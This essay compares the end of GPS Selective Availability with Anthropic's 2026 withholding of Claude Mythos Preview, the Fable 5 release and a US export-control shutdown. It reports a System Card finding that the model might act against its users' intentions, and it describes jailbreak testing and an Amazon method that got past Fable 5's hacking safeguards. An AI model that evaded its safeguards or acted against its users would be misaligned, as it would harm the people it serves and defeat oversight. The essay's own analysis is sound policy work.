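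The federal government ran some of these stations itself. The Coast Guard operated a differential service for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was building one for aircraft. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on the day of the switch-off, a transport official put his department's spending on such systems at $100 million to $120 million that year. The government was therefore paying to remove an error that another part of it was adding. Differential systems also correct for atmospheric disturbances and warn users of faulty satellites, and the government kept them after the switch-off.

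The restriction did little to hold back users who were willing to pay for better equipment, such as surveyors. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that 20% of American surveyors had adopted GPS by 1990, when Selective Availability began, and 72% by 2000. An enemy army would have found the workaround harder to use, because accuracy falls with distance from the reference station, so the army would have needed stations near its targets. But a state could prepare them in advance.

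Foreign alternatives mattered too, though officials played this down in public. Russia had a satellite system called GLONASS, and European governments were considering one of their own, Galileo. In a memo of 28 April 2000, the President's national security and science advisers told him that ending Selective Availability might influence the Europeans, and wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development" (declassified file, Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). Three days later, a reporter asked whether foreign systems had helped prompt the decision. James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, answered that they were "not really a driver". He may not have known about the memo, which was secret at the time.

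The attempt failed, and Galileo began early service in 2016. Clinton's order had left the Air Force able to turn Selective Availability back on, which would have done little to reassure a European government that wanted a signal the United States could not degrade.

Meanwhile, civilians had come to depend on GPS. By 2000 more than four million receivers were in use, and officials expected sales of equipment and services to reach $8 billion that year. Mobile phone networks and cash machines relied on GPS for timing. Regulators were about to require new mobile phones to report their location in emergency calls. With an error of 100 metres, a dispatcher could not tell which side of a motorway a caller was on.

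None of this would have persuaded the Pentagon if it had no other way to keep the signal from an enemy. Arthur Money, the assistant defense secretary responsible, told reporters that American forces used GPS to guide precision weapons and wanted to deny adversaries the same ability. The policy had always been to keep Selective Availability until the military could block the signal in one region and not elsewhere. He declined to say how the blocking worked, but agreed that forces could deny GPS in the Balkans without affecting Berlin or Athens.

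The dates fit his account. Money asked the joint staff in December 1998 to plan for the end of Selective Availability. The final test of regional denial came just before the staff recommended the change in February 2000, and Clinton approved it in April. According to the advisers' memo, Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of a better civilian signal far outweighed it. Outsiders cannot check Cohen's reasoning because the government has blacked out almost all of Cohen's memo.

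Aviation Today records another theory, that the White House wanted to help Vice President Gore's presidential campaign. Reporters at the briefing noticed that an international conference on radio frequencies, where the United States would seek space for a new GPS signal, began the following week. Money denied that this was the motive. Either motive could explain why the government chose that week, but it had committed four years earlier to ending the restriction by 2006.

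### The switch-off

The change took effect shortly after midnight in Washington on 2 May 2000. It was essentially a software command that cost almost nothing, and existing receivers improved at once without modification. The government had predicted that civilian accuracy would go from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week* reports a circular error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours, but that came from a single receiver over a short period, so it is not fairly comparable with the 95% figure of 100 metres. A better comparison for ordinary use is O'Connor and colleagues' figure of roughly 8 metres 95% of the time in 2019.

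The military kept its encrypted service, and Clinton's order left on Anti-Spoof, which protects the system from malicious interference. His advisers also wanted to keep Selective Availability in reserve, partly because removing it would be expensive and partly in case an unexpected threat emerged. In September 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without Selective Availability, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

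### What civilian use was worth

The US government's standards agency paid RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the economic benefits of GPS. O'Connor and colleagues at the institute put the benefit to the American private sector at about $1.4 trillion between 1984 and 2017, in 2017 dollars, with a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. They recommend treating the figure as a rough order of magnitude.

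They compared the real economy with one in which civilians never got GPS but older systems kept running, and counted only what GPS added beyond the alternatives. The main alternative was Loran, a network of land-based radio stations that ships used for navigation. They interviewed almost 200 experts and polled surveyors and smartphone users. For some industries they measured lower costs or higher output, and for others what customers would pay for the service. They estimated a benefit close to zero for finance, since traders could have got accurate enough time from other sources.

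Half the total comes from telecommunications, the weakest part of the estimate. The estimate assumes that without GPS the United States would not have had 4G mobile networks, which need very precise timing. It includes two values for the faster connections. Companies paid $81 billion at auction for the radio frequencies that 4G used, while consumers would have paid $686 billion for the extra speed, judging by what households will pay for faster broadband at home. The headline total uses the higher figure. Using the lower one, and leaving every other industry unchanged, reduces the total to about $750 billion, below the bottom of the published range.

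The assumption about 4G is also doubtful, because most of the telecommunications experts interviewed for the study thought the industry would have advanced at a similar pace with another source of timing. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, found it contradictory to call GPS transformative while assuming that Loran and other systems would have kept improving without it. Leveson (2019), in a presentation to the government's advisory board on satellite navigation, pointed out that the estimate also implicitly includes the benefits of foreign satellite systems.

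This estimate covers GPS as a whole, including the years when the signal was degraded, so even a perfect version would not show what Clinton's decision was worth. It also leaves out the military value, so it can't show whether the restriction was justified while it lasted. About 90% of the benefits came after 2010, once smartphones and fast mobile networks had spread. Officials deciding in 1990 how much accuracy to give the public could not have known most of what people would do with it. A government that weighs a known military advantage against civilian uses not yet invented will probably undervalue the civilian uses.

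### How far the precedent reaches

The GPS case supports the view that a state can keep an exclusive advantage without keeping the technology secret. Selective Availability let the United States reserve a more precise signal for its forces while surveyors, shipping companies and drivers built an industry on the weaker one. AI developers try something similar when they sell the public a model with its hacking functions removed. The military's advantage shrank over time because the degraded signal still contained most of the information that users needed, and they supplied the rest themselves. Users of a restricted model might do the same by combining it with other software or with a less restricted model.

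The GPS case gives less support to the idea that the benefits of sharing a capability eventually outweigh the advantage of withholding it. The Pentagon agreed to stop degrading the civilian signal once it had a less disruptive way to protect the same military advantage, which was to deny the signal regionally. The record contains no evidence that it would have accepted losing that advantage otherwise. Regional denial worked because a battlefield is in a particular place. Someone using an AI model to break into a network can be anywhere, so a developer or government would have to restrict particular users or requests instead, and attackers can lie about who they are and what their requests are for.

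Ownership of GPS was also much simpler. The United States government built the system, paid about half a billion dollars a year to run and improve it, and could change the signal for the whole world with one order. It had no investors to repay and no American competitor to restrain. For many years GPS was the only comprehensive signal of its kind. O'Connor and colleagues date the full operation of GLONASS to 2010, a decade after Selective Availability ended. AI companies, by contrast, usually catch up with each other within months.

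The largest difference between GPS and AI models is that nobody could copy GPS by using it. A company with a differential station could correct the signal, but it still needed the American satellites, and the Air Force could still degrade or block what they sent. The United States could therefore open the signal in 2000 and keep the power to restrict it again. A rival that wanted independence had to launch its own satellites, which took Europe until 2016. Competitors can copy a public AI model through distillation, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

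## Claude Mythos Preview, held back by its own developer

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason. Selected organisations would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. No government had ordered Anthropic to withhold the model, and according to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it either.

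Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. They first spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's internal systems, a step Anthropic had not taken with any earlier model.

### What the model could do

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The company's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model's hacking skill emerged from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

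According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic relied on the model to rate the severity of most of these flaws, but hired security experts to review 198 of the reports. The experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases.

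The larger improvement was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, did this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The System Card describes a similar test, which was easier than attacking a real user because it left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success in that test relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws.

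The most useful outside evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of a network that runs industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version tested in May finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

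Neither simulation had people defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but was unsure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model did better the longer it worked. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and price use. At the price Anthropic later charged, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's inference that if results keep improving with money, the owner of a system has to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

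### Who got access and what they paid

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Under the terms, they could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block risky requests, since defenders often need to make the same requests as attackers.

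Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026).

At the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed the plan. Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had objected to. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand, so by then it was probably no longer deciding alone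 who got access. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* puts the total in early June at more than 200 companies and governments.

### Danger and a head start for defenders

Anthropic says it held Claude Mythos Preview back because a public release would have helped attackers before defenders had repaired their software. If that was the reason, we would expect Anthropic to have given access first to organisations whose software many others rely on, and to have delayed a public version until repairs or safeguards were in place.

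The choice of partners is consistent with a security motive, since Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But there may have been other motives too, because Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which maintain software or equipment that much of the world uses, also had deals to supply Anthropic with computing power.

Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would limit the head start.

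Many flaws were therefore probably still unfixed when Anthropic released a public version on 9 June, so the case for releasing it rested on safeguards. Anthropic's statements about these safeguards are hard to reconcile. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for less precise safeguards. It had wanted ones that would stop attackers without obstructing legitimate security work, but the ones it released obstructed both.

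The restriction to cybersecurity is also odd if Anthropic was worried only about misuse by outsiders, since a bank it trusts with a hacking tool could presumably be trusted to write ordinary software with it too. Anthropic may have been worried about the model's own behaviour, since the System Card says that the model probably posed a greater risk of acting against its users' intentions than any earlier Anthropic model. Banning ordinary work would also have saved computing power.

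### The cost of serving each extra user

Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that each extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, whereas ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing to supply to another customer. A developer without enough chips would charge a high price and admit customers slowly, then open the service more widely once it had more capacity or a cheaper model.

Much of this happened. Mythos Preview was expensive, and Anthropic had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times. Leicht reports that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors a lack of computing power explained the delay, though OpenAI, as a competitor, had an interest in saying so. Government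 officials had similar doubts. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in response to a report about adding some 70 companies. Anthropic could still have had ample capacity for 120 organisations but far too little for the general public.

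Events in June suggest that Anthropic did have too little capacity. The public version cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for it separately until the company had enough capacity to include it again.

A shortage of computing power can't explain the whole decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have sold the model publicly and let the high price limit demand. Instead it offered up to $100 million of free usage, or about $2 million for each of the first fifty organisations if they shared it equally. The public version also refused to help with hacking, but this saved little computing power because Anthropic passed those requests to another large model.

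### Protection from distillation

Withholding a model also stops competitors from training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into a cheap commodity. In February, Anthropic had complained of "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese companies. If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to prevent distillation, it was protecting the model's value, regardless of what it said about danger.

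Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were all launch partners even though they develop AI models themselves, which suggests that copying wasn't Anthropic's main worry. This evidence isn't decisive, since Anthropic could hold known partners to a contract and monitor their use, which is much harder with customers who hide their identity. Still, the announcement of Project Glasswing never mentions distillation, and a worry about copying doesn't explain the focus on companies with critical software.

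The terms of the public release are better evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. In June it began using a weaker model to answer requests that looked like attempts at distillation. It said this was for safety, because a copy of its model could reach the public without safeguards. The measure also protects its revenue and, by the decision rule given earlier, weakens the case for keeping the model secret.

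Another restriction is harder to justify by the risk of hacking. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Anthropic secretly weakened the public model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. After a backlash, it agreed to tell users when this happened but kept the restriction. The essay accuses Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. The accusation is plausible here, but it concerns what Anthropic did after deciding to release a model.

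### Publicity

Critics suspected that the restriction was partly marketing. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* observes that exclusivity made the model more desirable. Within days, the board of an Asian bank asked its chief executive how the bank could get access. In Washington, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the largest American banks to discuss the risks. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls such restrictions "great marketing", because a product that the government thinks nobody should have will look very valuable when it goes on sale. That essay responds to the government's later interventions, but its argument applies just as well to the April restriction.

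If publicity was the main purpose, Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate. AI Directory notes that the company did not fully share the test results behind its warning, so outsiders could not check everything it claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that the warning could have come months earlier or later, although he thought the wider risk of AI-assisted hacking was real. Carlini and colleagues themselves write that Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

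OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 gave people a reason to be sceptical. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, looking for signs of misuse between releases. Also in August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Companies later sold the public access to models that wrote far better than GPT-2.

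The claims about Mythos Preview were easier to test than the fear about GPT-2, which was a prediction of how people might use fluent text. The best reply to the critics is that Anthropic's main claim, about the model's skill, held up. Willison wrote a week after the announcement that the AI Security Institute's results supported it. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some flaws that it could not yet describe. Once the repairs are available, it can publish the full descriptions, and anyone can check whether they match the fingerprints.

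Leicht also replies that OpenAI soon restricted a similar model of its own. This is weaker evidence, because a competitor might copy a successful marketing campaign as readily as a sensible precaution. Anthropic may well have welcomed the attention, but a true warning can also be good advertising, so the benefit doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger.

Danger is the best of the four explanations for which ability Anthropic restricted and whom it gave access to. A shortage of computing power probably made the decision easier, since Anthropic would have struggled to serve the public anyway.

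### Choosing winners among security firms

Whatever Anthropic's reasons, vetted access gave it power over the cybersecurity industry, which it had only recently joined. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while competitors without it had to search for flaws with weaker models. If the firms with access find more flaws and build better products, customers will move to them, and Anthropic's choice of partners will have helped decide which firms succeed.

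Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way, so a firm that Anthropic turned down could apply there, but it still needed an AI developer's approval. Outside security, a company that makes programming tools can't adapt them to a model it isn't allowed to use, and some of its customers may switch to the AI developer's own tools.

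Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, while deciding which other security firms may use its best model. Claude Security runs on Anthropic's public models, which limits the advantage, but a firm that applies for access may still be asking a competitor for permission.

As long as the model isn't public, someone has to choose who gets access. The choice would be less arbitrary if the developer published its criteria and let an outside body apply them. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Anthropic also has to deal with the number of applicants. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced security tools, at least a thousand times as many as had access in June.

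### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it introduced two successors, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two differ in their safeguards, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that they share the same underlying model.

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Anthropic had arranged for most biology questions to go to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would often get the older model, while a programmer would usually get Fable 5. Mythos 5 answers the hacking requests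 that Fable 5 does not. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still block hacking.

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule them out completely. It hoped to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch people using them before they did much harm. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

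Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The lower price and the new safeguards arrived on the same day, nine weeks after the first announcement, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether cost or the risk of misuse had delayed a public version. The remaining restrictions are more informative. Anthropic sold the public the model's programming and office skills, where most of the shared value lies, but limited its hacking ability to approved users.

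A government order took both models offline later that month, but they eventually returned. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its vetting programme for security professionals to three levels of access and said Glasswing members would move into one of them. Six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was still vetting anyone who wanted to use its models' most advanced hacking abilities.

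## The export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

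### From launch to shutdown

Before Fable 5 came out, officials were already worried about who was using Mythos. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, according to a Wired report relayed by Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China, but its parent group has large interests there. Anthropic complied immediately, before anyone had threatened export controls.

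After the launch on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Fortune (2026). *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* cites another source who says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials may already have been looking for problems with the model.

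Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met about it the next morning. Officials later told Politico that they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and issued the order as a last resort. According to Fortune (2026), Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in one call that he was making a bad decision.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the company couldn't simply block foreigners because customers register with an email address,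 which doesn't show their nationality, and can disguise their location with commercial software. An American customer could also forward the model's answers abroad. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, though its older models stayed on sale.

### Two accounts of Amazon's finding

David Sacks, who had recently been the administration's chief AI adviser, gave the government's side on X the following day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, where he says he is setting out what he believes to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. His account is therefore partly second-hand. Anthropic had given its version the evening before in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

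| | The government, as Sacks described it | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities | A narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| How serious it was | Serious enough to let someone operate a "cyber weapon" | No worse than what other public models allow |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak |
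| Why the government acted | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | The government misunderstood the finding |

Lutnick's letter confirms what the government ordered but gives no reason. The best outside evidence about the finding comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has held two government advisory roles. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports her conclusion that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work on software with known flaws. An attacker could use the same output to locate those flaws, but the method did not unlock Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

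Anthropic later tested whether other models could match the results. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but security specialists who use these models every day said much the same. Anthropic also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department that had issued the order, found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

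Anthropic's description of the finding has better support than Sacks's. But comparing Fable 5 with weaker models doesn't fully answer him, because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking. Officials could reasonably have feared that a method that unlocked one minor ability would lead to others. Anthropic replies that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method got past only those blocks. Testers had still not found a universal jailbreak.

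Amodei's alleged refusal is harder to check. Anthropic's statement that evening doesn't mention any request to fix or withdraw the model. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when his department had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to act voluntarily. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard.

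### How export law reached a hosted model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a Commerce Department bureau administers the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a company to get a licence before sending certain items abroad. The regulations were written to cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled design to another country can count as an export.

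The deemed-export rule extends export controls to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't count permanent residents as foreigners.

The department normally controls items by putting them on a public list. It can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, notifying the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

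Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the regulation concerns certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter didn't say what military-intelligence use the models would serve. It also cited a second provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

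It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Export law could plausibly cover a model's weights, because whoever receives them has the technology itself, but a customer of a hosted model receives only answers. The department said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover them.

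The government could argue that access to a model amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished program. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make access to a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

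Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some answers themselves count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Customers clearly receive the answers. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous ones. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

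The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights directly by putting them on the control list, and had capped chip exports to particular countries. President Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". So a year later the department had no listed category for Anthropic's models and used a letter instead. The old rule would not have settled the matter either, because ordinary users don't receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. It would have applied most clearly to the company's foreign researchers.

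Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing that using a model remotely is not a release. The company also claimed that the model and its answers are informational materials, which another federal law protects from some trade restrictions. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal theory was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain".

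### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could carry out this order because it replaced a nationality test with a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed offline.

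He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had warned two weeks earlier that any attempt to fix the problem would only make the model less useful to defenders.

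In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's promises. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists these as detecting and reporting security risks, disclosing malicious use, and working with the government on how to release current and future models. The department can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

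Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will let government testers try major new models and their safeguards before release, and will supply staff and computing power for joint research. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly and help write a voluntary industry standard. The company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but such commitments are less voluntary when the government can respond to a breach by taking the product off the market.

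The dispute also led Anthropic to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the last, because it was simple. Officials who heard that the safeguards were easy to bypass, and engineers who saw how little an attacker gained by bypassing them, could have been describing the same finding.

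### Danger, value or politics

It is natural to suspect that political conflict was behind the order, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. After the company refused to loosen its contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its models. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that the R Street Institute says no American company had received before. Relations seemed to improve on 17 April, when Bessent joined a meeting between Wiles and Amodei that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a possible thaw.

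After the June order, Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat". But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) places her involvement after the shutdown, so her involvement can't have caused the order, although it may have hurt the later talks.

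Sacks denied any link with earlier disputes, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated". Officials could be expected to say this, but the way the order ended is better evidence. Commerce lifted it while Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, and the published terms contain no concession on surveillance or weapons. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic over those issues would probably have demanded one. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 the same month, so Anthropic was not the only company it restrained. Bad relations probably made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances, but they don't seem to have been the reason for the order.

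The danger Sacks described explains the order's timing better than its scope. A jailbroken model is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order barred only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and provided to vetted partners. A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards is not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from a bank that already had permission to use the model's hacking skills.

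A suspicion about China would explain both features. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Lutnick's later letter refers to "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled item reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The earlier request about SK Telecom is also consistent with this suspicion. But the report relies on one unnamed person, and Anthropic said that officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The order's scope may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because export law restricts foreigners whatever the officials' concern is.

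If China was the concern, the danger of Mythos is hard to separate from its value. Chinese hackers might have used it to attack American networks, or a Chinese lab might have distilled it and reduced the American lead. But the administration was not consistently protecting that lead. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies.

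Some people suspected a simpler reason for keeping the capability exclusive, which was that American intelligence agencies wanted software flaws left unrepaired so that they could exploit them. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, passes on this theory from Mark Gubrud but doubts it. The easing of 26 June counts against the theory, because it began by returning the best tool for finding flaws to more than 100 American organisations, many of which would use it to make repairs.

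### Objections from security researchers and industry

Two days after the shutdown, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* acknowledges that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but denies that they are "uniquely good". It argues that taking them away hurts defenders, who must follow the law, while attackers can turn to Chinese models that are only months behind.

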